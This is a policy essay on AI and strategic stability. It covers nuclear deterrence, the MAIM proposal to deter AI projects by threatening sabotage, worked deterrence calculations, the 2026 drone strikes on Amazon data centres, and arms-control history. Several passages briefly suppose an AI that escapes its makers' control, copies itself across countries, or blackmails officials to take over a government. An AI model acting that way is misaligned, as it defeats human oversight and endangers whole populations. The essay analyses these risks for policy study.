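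Some states have prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister for the commander to open after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the general staff did not respond. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully operational.

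Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. An AI with that power over officials could take over a government without disarming it.

### Shooting down the surviving missiles

Missile defence would be most useful after a first strike, when it might face a few dozen warheads instead of thousands. Stopping even a few dozen is far beyond the present American system, which has 44 interceptors. Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55%. If misses are independent, the defender needs to fire nine interceptors for a 99.9% chance of destroying one warhead, so 44 are enough for only four warheads.

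Pimpale expects AI to change this by making interceptors cheaper. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender cannot keep up. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, an interceptor might cost $100,000 while a less advanced rival still paid $1 million for each missile. A superpower could then afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

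Cheap decoys could cancel much of this advantage. Suppose each missile carries one warhead and ten convincing decoys at $10,000 each. The missile now costs $1.1 million, and the defender needs eleven interceptors, which also cost $1.1 million, even if none misses. With twenty decoys, the missile costs $1.2 million and the interceptors $2.1 million. AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but it would need reliable data about them, and the rival could alter its missile tests to mislead anyone watching.

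A country can also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it is concerned about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes. To protect a country from nuclear attack, an AI would therefore have to watch its ports, coasts and borders as well as stop missiles.

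### How reliable a disarming strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. At 99.9% per warhead, it rises to about 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance that at least one survives. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.997% chance of destroying each one.

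But warheads on the same submarine or truck are likely to be destroyed together. If the country keeps its 300 warheads on 30 of these vehicles, ten on each, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each vehicle has a 74% chance of destroying them all. A single breakthrough could also make many vehicles fail together. A sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design, and an intruder in the command system might stop every unit from receiving orders. In the extreme case, the success of the whole attack depends on whether one method works.

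| How the attack works | Chance of success | Chance that no warhead survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 separate targets | 99% against each | 5% | 3 |
| 300 separate targets | 99.9% against each | 74% | 0.3 |
| 30 vehicles with ten warheads each | 99% against each | 74% | 3 |
| One method that destroys all or none | 99% overall | 99% | 3 |

At 99% reliability, an average of three warheads survive in every case, but the attacker's chance of destroying every warhead ranges from 5% to 99%. This is a strong reason for a country to keep several kinds of weapon and more than one way to send orders, since a method for finding submarines doesn't help destroy missiles in silos.

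Relying on one method is also riskier for the attacker, because if it fails, all 300 warheads survive. No government could test the whole plan in advance. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine an official telling the president that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. If the president thought there was a 10% chance that China had fooled the AI, ordering an attack would mean accepting a 10% risk of losing most large American cities.

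Some strategists think a first strike could be worthwhile even if some enemy weapons survived, because losing two cities is better than losing twenty. American policy has long included damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer reach American cities. Most academic theorists reply that even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would do unbearable damage. That reply is convincing in peacetime, but it might not persuade a leader who thought nuclear war was about to begin anyway. More accurate missiles could make a first strike more tempting. Pimpale argues that they would allow smaller warheads, which would kill tens of thousands of people in the target country instead of millions.

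### How long the lead would have to be

A country with better AI would still need time to build the satellites, drones and interceptors. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years after the country gained a sufficient lead, and expects AI capable of such work in the 2030s. The United States is now six to seven months ahead of China. With a gap that small, China could design countermeasures using AI that is almost as good, and it would see much of the American construction as it happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require AI many generations ahead of a rival's.

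Software could bring a more sudden change. If an AI found submarines by reanalysing data the United States already had, rivals would see no new satellite or sensor. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could leave one side's weapons vulnerable for a time before it could respond. They add that armed forces would still need time to test the new methods and change their plans.

Deterrence will probably survive a lead of the present size. It would be much less secure against a lead of several years, or against an intelligence explosion that produced the same gap within months.

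### What nuclear threats cannot deter

A nuclear threat is believable only if the stakes could justify nuclear war. The United States did not threaten Russia with a nuclear strike to stop the invasion of Ukraine, because the invasion did not endanger American survival. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with much better AI could win similar wars with conventional weapons. If the United States fell behind, it might lose the ability to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still protect its own territory with nuclear threats. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so it could not protect itself in the same way.

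Most cyberattacks also fall below the nuclear threshold, and they are harder to trace than a missile. Even if American officials could prove that China was behind the Artex attacks on the CIA and FBI, no president would answer espionage with a nuclear strike. An attack that cut off power to half the country would be different, and in 2018 the US government said that a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack" on civilian infrastructure might justify a nuclear response.

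Cyberattacks have rarely had such large effects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes this mainly to a shortage of human experts, which AI could relieve. The largest attacks might then be serious enough to make a threat of nuclear retaliation credible. But the threat would still fail to deter attackers who expected to remain anonymous, and a victim that misidentified them might retaliate against an innocent country.

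Nuclear weapons cannot protect a country from economic decline either. If AI made China several times richer than the United States, the United States would have no attack to retaliate against. Fearon argues that extra wealth would not enable China to conquer a nuclear power, and North Korea's survival supports his argument. But the United States could lose customers, allies and influence without losing any territory.

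The threat of nuclear retaliation does not prevent theft either. The Soviet Union kept spying on America's nuclear programme after 1945, despite the American atomic monopoly. A government that wants another country's model weights will not expect a nuclear attack if its spies are caught, so the owner has to guard the weights.

An AI outside anyone's control could not be deterred by the usual threat of retaliation. It would have no capital city or population to lose, and its copies might be running in several countries, including the one making the threat. A state could threaten the government whose companies built the AI, which might encourage that government to supervise those companies better. Bombing data centres after the AI had escaped might destroy some copies, but that would be an attempt at defence rather than deterrence.

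Threats of retaliation also work badly against small groups. Fearon thinks the greatest dangers from AI to physical safety may come from individuals and groups that use it to make biological or chemical weapons. Some of them would be impossible to identify before an attack, and some would be willing to die.

### How an unfounded fear could lead to war

Leaders may think AI has made a disarming strike possible even if it never does. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Perry World House and RAND's collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it is. A mistaken belief could be hard to correct. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles, and some senior officials still doubted the result. The Modern War Institute points out that nobody will have a comparable way to detect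 a rival's first superintelligence.

American claims about AGI could cause alarm. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Even if he is wrong, a Chinese official who believed him would have reason to treat an American AGI project as preparation for an attack. Lalwani therefore advises governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon.

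A frightened state can make war more likely without intending to attack. It might let junior officers launch missiles, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states will be more tempted to automate launch decisions if they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

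Small increases in the yearly risk of an accident add up. Suppose fear of AI leads two rivals to take precautions that raise the chance of accidental nuclear war from 0.1% to 1% a year. The chance of such a war within twenty years would then rise from about 2% to about 18%. This could happen even if neither country came close to being able to disarm the other.

The danger would be greatest in a crisis, when each side might consider striking first because it feared the other was about to. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a longer-term reason for war, taken from an older theory of Fearon's. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot easily convince its rival that it will keep its promises afterwards, so the rival may prefer to fight before the balance changes. The rival might attack the AI project instead of the nuclear arsenal.

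Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a disarming strike, because so much could go wrong. He worries more about mutual fear in a crisis. Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. If each side knows the other can feed false images to its sensors, it has less reason to trust an AI that reports an opportunity to attack.

### Nuclear weapons against the three kinds of hostile AI

Nuclear deterrence works best against an AI that obeys a hostile government. Such a government has cities to lose, so it would be reluctant to use even a very capable AI to invade a nuclear-armed country or destroy its economy. That reluctance provides much of the protection that supporters of a friendly AGI want against China. Keeping more submarines at sea, building decoys and securing command networks would address a fear of conquest more directly than racing to superintelligence. These measures might fail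 if an intelligence explosion outpaced them, and they would not stop smaller attacks. Most countries would also have to rely on an ally's nuclear weapons.

How well deterrence works against a stolen or copied AI system depends on who is using the system. A government with a stolen model still has to fear retaliation for a major attack, but a criminal gang with a downloaded copy does not. Nuclear weapons do not help prevent the theft or recover the file in either case.

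Nuclear weapons offer almost no protection against an AI that has escaped its makers' control, because they cannot influence what it does. They may give governments a reason to supervise their own laboratories, since a disaster that began in one country could provoke another country. But a state that mistook the AI's actions for a rival's attack might retaliate against a government that had itself lost control of the AI.

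## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government could also try to stop a dangerous AI project before it is finished. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, built a strategy on this idea. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would expect its rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatened to dominate them, and so would not start one.

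Rivals would have reason to fear such a project whether or not its builder could control the AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that promises would not reassure them. Russia, for example, would not be comforted if the United States said the system was only for peaceful purposes.

If the threat works, no state can build a superintelligence alone, so no state needs to build one first. An American government that feared a Chinese superintelligence would need to be able to disrupt Chinese data centres, which is much easier than building a friendly superintelligence. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage can also stop a project whose AI would have escaped its makers' control, as long as the attack comes before the escape. In return, the United States would have to accept that China could sabotage American projects.

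The proposed responses escalate from spying to covert operations that spoil a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the supply of chips. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney suggests that China might hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinate leading researchers or, at the extreme, explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to burn out electronics across the continent. A state would start with the milder responses, which gives its rival time to back down.

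Several measures are meant to keep this standoff from turning into a war. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They would build data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that made them look like they were preparing to seek dominance. Over time, they would allow mutual inspections.

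Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might not want laboratories to reach level five, the top of RAND's security scale, because rivals need to see what is going on inside. But a spy who can watch a project can often copy its weights too, so a country that limited its security for this reason would make theft easier in order to make a rival's superintelligence less likely.

### Whether rivals already behave this way

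Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made a prediction as well as a recommendation. They thought rival powers were already moving towards MAIM, whether or not anyone adopted it as a policy. Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and puts a probability on each:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China then attacks American AI effectively enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
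3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, and the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight. Still, by these estimates the whole chain is less likely than not to happen, even though each step is probable.

David Abecassis, who also worked on the proposed treaty against superintelligence discussed earlier, asks in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage against AI projects, apart from export controls. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, gives one answer in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he writes that most reports on Chinese thinking find no sense of an approaching strategic defeat. MAIM therefore does not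 describe the present very well, but it could describe a later stage, once both governments believed that superintelligence was close.

### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress past a disputed threshold |
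| When the response comes | After the act | Before the project is finished |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | The project, or some months of work |
| What each side must protect | Its means of retaliation | Its means of spying and sabotage |
| What each side must leave exposed | Its population | Its AI projects |

Strategists call the nuclear threat deterrence by punishment, because retaliation would make an attacker regret even a successful attack. Threatening sabotage is deterrence by denial, because sabotage would make the rival's AI project less likely to succeed. Abecassis points out that denial usually carries less risk of escalation but may not deter anyone unless it makes failure almost certain.

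In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They say its red lines are unclear, rivals can see little of each other's work, and a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They are right that a state can fear sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out, but their answer does not address how little rivals can see. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can wait until after an attack, sabotage requires noticing the project in time.

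### A worked example

Suppose an AI project is worth 100 to its builder if it survives. Rivals detect it in time with probability 0.9, and if they do, their sabotage works with probability 0.9. Each attempt at the project costs the builder 20, whether or not the project survives.

The sabotage stops the project 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the project survives 19% of the time. The builder's expected gain is 19, and its expected loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The builder comes out slightly ahead on average, so the threat fails to deter it.

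Now suppose a state could win the same prize by attacking a nuclear power, but would lose 10,000 if that power retaliated. Even a 2% chance of retaliation means an expected loss of 200, twice the value of the prize. A nuclear threat can therefore deter an enemy who is 98% sure it is a bluff, while a threat of sabotage may not deter a rival even if everyone expects the sabotage to work.

The example assumes that rivals make one attempt, that detection and success are independent, that the builder loses nothing by holding back, and that the builder cares only about the average outcome. A cautious government might refuse an 81% chance of losing a huge investment, as Abecassis acknowledges. But a government that suspected its rival of having a secret project would expect to lose something by holding back.

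The result is sensitive to how well sabotage works:

| Chance that sabotage works once rivals detect the project | Chance the project survives | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 37 | 18 | No |
| 90% | 19% | 19 | 18 | No, narrowly |
| 95% | 14.5% | 14.5 | 18 | Yes |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 18 | Yes |

The size of the prize matters more. People who fear a decisive strategic advantage think that superintelligence is worth far more than five times the cost of being sabotaged. If the prize is 1,000 and nothing else changes, even perfect sabotage leaves an expected gain of 100 against a loss of 18. To deter the project, rivals would have to detect it more than 98% of the time or threaten much greater harm, such as attacks on the rest of the country, which is deterrence by punishment again. So if the winner would take everything, sabotage is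 easier to justify, but the threat of it is less likely to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that is determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend money on protecting its project, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn what it intended. The worked example partly supports them, because the builder goes ahead but its project still fails four times out of five. The rivals would usually have stopped the project, but they would have had to carry out the attack instead of merely threatening it.

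### Seeing a rival's progress

The figure of 90% for detection may be too high. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China can monitor the other's AI projects well enough. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although China's AI companies were already an important target for American intelligence.

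Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might come faster than analysts could recognise it, and that the work is dispersed. When he wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were working on leading models, some at several sites. His other worry is that a government that finds foreign agents in a laboratory cannot easily tell whether they came to monitor its progress or to steal the work.

Either kind of mistake could be disastrous. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and took it for a superintelligence project, it might attack needlessly, and if it overlooked a real project, China might win the race to superintelligence. Arnold thinks that fear of missing a real project would push both governments towards attacking on a false alarm, especially since each would know that the other was thinking the same way.

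Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but say that it applies to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to agree to inspections, which would let each see more of what its rivals are doing. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to get them by making the threat. A government could partly avoid this problem by starting with the information it already gets from spies, but its first threats would then be based on weaker evidence than inspections would later provide.

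### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect it to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for that. He also worries about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. AI research is already becoming automated step by step. A laboratory that kept one employee to approve each experiment might claim that its research was not fully autonomous, even if the AI did everything else.

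The reply is that deterrence does not require an exact line. The United States has not said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but the possibility probably makes Russia more careful.

These comparisons help less than they seem to. A pilot knows when he has crossed a border, and everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the power grid. But AI developers often cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after training it, so a company could cross a rival's line without knowing it.

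Abecassis would repair MAIM by drawing the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other governments could detect both fairly easily and would have more time to act. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. A larger problem is that both countries crossed any such line years ago, so the threat would have to make them give up data centres they already use. Strategists since Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear bargaining in the 1960s, have thought it harder to make a state undo something than to deter it from starting. An earlier line would therefore need a much stronger threat behind it, or an agreement.

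### Attacking a nuclear power

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made the most serious objection to MAIM. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using its nuclear weapons. If one side got close to superintelligence, it might also become able to block an attack, so its rival would have to strike early, when it was least sure of the danger. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

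They also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They add that rivals would have reasons to attack even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives them options short of firing missiles. This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful race. But a public policy of sabotage could create new dangers, because a government that expected an attack would hide its projects and might mistake an ordinary power failure at a data centre for the start of one.

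States have often sabotaged weapons programmes. The Allies attacked Germany's during the Second World War, and the United States and Israel used malware against Iran's. The United States also used cyber sabotage against North Korea, which already had the bomb. As far as anyone knows, though, no state has bombed the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969. Both decided against it, although China was far weaker than it is now. This record makes the threats on the lower steps of the MAIM ladder, such as cyber sabotage, believable, but those on the upper steps, such as missile strikes, doubtful.

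Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case in which the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power, and suggest that a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and could check from the air whether the Soviet Union was removing them, whereas a president who ordered a strike on a Chinese data centre would probably be relying on a disputed judgment about software.

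How leaders judge that risk depends on what they believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war, to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarises the answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for anyone who advises governments, because officials who learn what a superintelligence might do could become more careful with their own projects and more willing to attack someone else's. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM would want China to worry more about an American superintelligence, though that worry would also make a Chinese attack more likely.

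### Hiding, fortifying and rebuilding

A state could also respond to threats by making its projects harder to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this would work soon. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground. Protecting them would take money and time that the state needs for the race. Delaney mentions that a state could instead spread one training run over many sites.

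Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see an advantage in MAIM because, unlike a race, it slows both sides down. But if laboratories became secure against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. A country that improves its computer security for good reasons, such as keeping criminals away from its models, could therefore make matters worse by removing its rivals' safest means of sabotage.

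Even a successful attack may not achieve much. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore the last good one if someone corrupts the model. Malware that destroys equipment rarely reaches all of it. Stuxnet, the program used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the war games he has taken part in, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects but never stopped them.

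How long a physical attack would delay a project depends mainly on the supply of new chips. The table shows how long a country would take to recover the training capacity it had before an attack. It assumes that over the following year the country receives, at a steady rate, as many AI chips as it had before the attack, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the rate used earlier.

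| Share of chips destroyed | Deliveries continue | Deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 3 months | about 8 months |
| 90% | about 6 months | about 25 months |

These times may be too short, because researchers with fewer chips would also improve their algorithms more slowly, and new chips need buildings and electricity. Even so, destroying half of America's AI chips might set the country back only a few months, and Chinese developers might not catch up in that time.

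Cutting off deliveries does much more. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Washington already restricts China's supply with export rules, but Beijing would probably have to blockade or attack Taiwan to stop TSMC's exports, and that could start the war MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Sabotage also gains little time if each failure causes only a short delay. In the worked example, each attempt to build the system has a 19% chance of surviving, so a builder that started again after every failure would fail about four times on average before it succeeded. Its rivals would gain about a year if each failure set it back three months, and more than eight years if each set it back two years. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect sabotage to hold off superintelligence forever, but they want it to give governments some years to set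 up something more stable. The value of MAIM therefore depends on what governments do with that time.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iran attacked large Amazon data centres with drones. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the water used to put out fires did further harm. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and cited the Uptime Institute as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

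Cloud companies divide each region into separate "availability zones" so that a fire or power cut in one does not affect the others. The strikes took down two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in September Amazon announced it could not recover data held only in one of them, and that its Bahrain region was still offline. Customers with copies elsewhere had moved their work to other regions.

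For MAIM, the attacks are evidence that a fairly weak state can use drones to put a modern data centre out of action for at least six months. But an AI developer with a copy of its weights in another country would have lost only chips and time, and kept the model. Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so an attacker would have to hit far more than three sites to slow down a superpower.

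The attacks are weaker evidence of whether a state would dare to strike a nuclear rival in peacetime. Iran was already at war, and it hit American property in two Gulf countries that have no nuclear weapons. The targets were also general cloud facilities, and no report has described them as being used to train a leading AI model.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq similarly moved its weapons programme into secret sites and expanded it. A strike on an AI project could also make the project harder to find and better protected against the next strike.

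### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would improve their intelligence about AI, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, the United States would prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents, and disperse and protect its data centres so that no first strike could succeed.

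Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War. In his view, peace held because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. The nuclear comparison supports him here. Missiles hidden in submarines made each side less afraid of a surprise attack, and protected data centres might do the same. But supporters of MAIM would see that protection as a sign that a country was preparing for an AI race.

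The two sides disagree because they expect superintelligence to arrive in different ways. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and slowed in others by the need for experiments and manufacturing. No single step would then give one country control over the rest, and a rival would have time to adapt. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could put one country far ahead within months. If they are right, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep just when it mattered, because the country falling behind would believe it was about to lose its independence. Protected data centres would also make it harder to stop a project that was escaping its makers' control.

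The evidence so far fits Mazarr's account better, since the leading countries have stayed within months of each other. But that evidence comes from a period in which people still direct the research, and MAIM is a response to what might happen once they no longer do. A government that chose restraint would want early warning of that change in a rival's laboratories, but spying alone is unlikely to provide it reliably.

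## Agreements between rivals, from the Baruch Plan to the talks of 2026

An agreement that kept every country from building a superintelligence would remove the main reason for building a friendly one first. American and Soviet diplomats tried to reach a similar agreement on the atomic bomb in 1946 and failed. From 1972, their successors agreed to limit both countries' arsenals, and several of those limits held for decades.

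### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to prepare the American position. A board under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity agency, advised the committee. The board's leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos.

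The board first considered letting each country run its own atomic industry while inspectors made sure nobody built a bomb. It rejected this idea because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Inspectors would have had to guess what the managers intended, and governments would have had strong reasons to mislead them.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March, proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and large reactors, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine, under licence. Cheating would then be easier to recognise, because an inspector who found a national uranium mine would know it broke the rules without having to establish its purpose.

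The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert everyone else, and its rivals would have plants of their own with which to start making bombs. The design therefore relied more on early warning than on punishment. It also relied on the board's belief that producers could "denature" plutonium, or make it useless for bombs by changing its mixture of isotopes. Denaturing turned out to be much less reliable than the board hoped.

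### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN commission. On June 14, 1946, Baruch added that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no Security Council member could veto it. The Soviet Union was usually outnumbered at the UN and depended on its veto, so the change would have let an American-led majority vote to punish it. Acheson thought the change was provocative, and also pointless because punishing a great power meant war and a treaty could not determine whether other countries would fight.

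The order of the steps was just as hard to agree on. Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its remaining secrets only when the control system was working. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. If the process broke down halfway, the Americans would still have their bombs and know where the Soviet mines were.

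Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, then work out the controls, with the veto intact. If this process broke down halfway, the United States would have lost its bombs, and nobody would have inspected the Soviet Union, which was building its own.

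In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific while the diplomats were still talking. That month Gromyko rejected the American plan, as a whole and in its separate parts. On December 25 Soviet physicists started up their first reactor. Five days later the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council.

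### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Some people blame Baruch. Oppenheimer later said that he had given up hope on the day Baruch was appointed. On this view, a plan that left the veto alone and had a fairer order of steps might have led to serious negotiations.

Others think Stalin would have refused any plan. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin saw the American monopoly as a threat to the balance of power and wanted a Soviet bomb to restore that balance. Stalin gave the bomb programme top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. International ownership would also have brought foreigners into Soviet mines and laboratories. Even much weaker inspections were unacceptable to Moscow for most of the Cold War, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this a stumbling block to arms control.

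American support for the plan may also have been shallow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical proposals can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. A government could back the plan in public because it expected Moscow to refuse.

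The evidence about Stalin is the strongest, since the Soviet bomb programme never slowed down for the talks. But nobody offered him a plan that could collapse halfway without leaving the Soviet Union worse off, so the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan doesn't prove that every plan would have failed.

The leading country would at least have to give up less under an AI agreement. It would give up only the chance to build a superintelligence first, whereas the United States had to offer to give up bombs it already owned.

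### Why later limits on nuclear weapons held

When the superpowers signed their first agreements on strategic arms in 1972, each had more than a thousand land-based missiles. Neither could disarm the other, so a freeze did not leave either side permanently weak. The agreements limited missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes), which satellites could count. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

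Large arsenals also made a little cheating tolerable. If a country with 1,000 missiles had secretly built 50 more, the balance would hardly have changed. Under the Baruch Plan, a country that hid 50 bombs would have been the only nuclear power in the world. A ban on superintelligence has the same problem, because one successful secret project might be enough to dominate everyone else.

Counting launchers also had a weakness. Engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile, so both sides could aim more warheads at each other while obeying the limits. A limit on AI chips would have the same problem, since better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model.

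The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by letting inspectors visit missile bases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed and which looked identical from outside. The two missiles had different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing.

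Fujimoto and Benz point out that any trained expert could check such a measurement, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will do harm. This is a serious problem for an agreement to build only safe AI. It matters less for an agreement to limit the size of training runs, because inspectors would only need to know what the chips had done, not how the resulting model would behave.

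The 1972 ban on biological weapons shows the danger of agreements without checks. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it with an enormous secret programme. A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and it is similarly hard to tell what a data centre is being used for. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have the same fear.

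Even a treaty with good inspections can end for unrelated reasons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026, after fifteen years. Some proposed AI agreements would need to last longer, through any crisis over Taiwan.

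### How rivals could check limits on AI

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three problems: keeping new chips from being diverted, finding chips that are already hidden, and making sure monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

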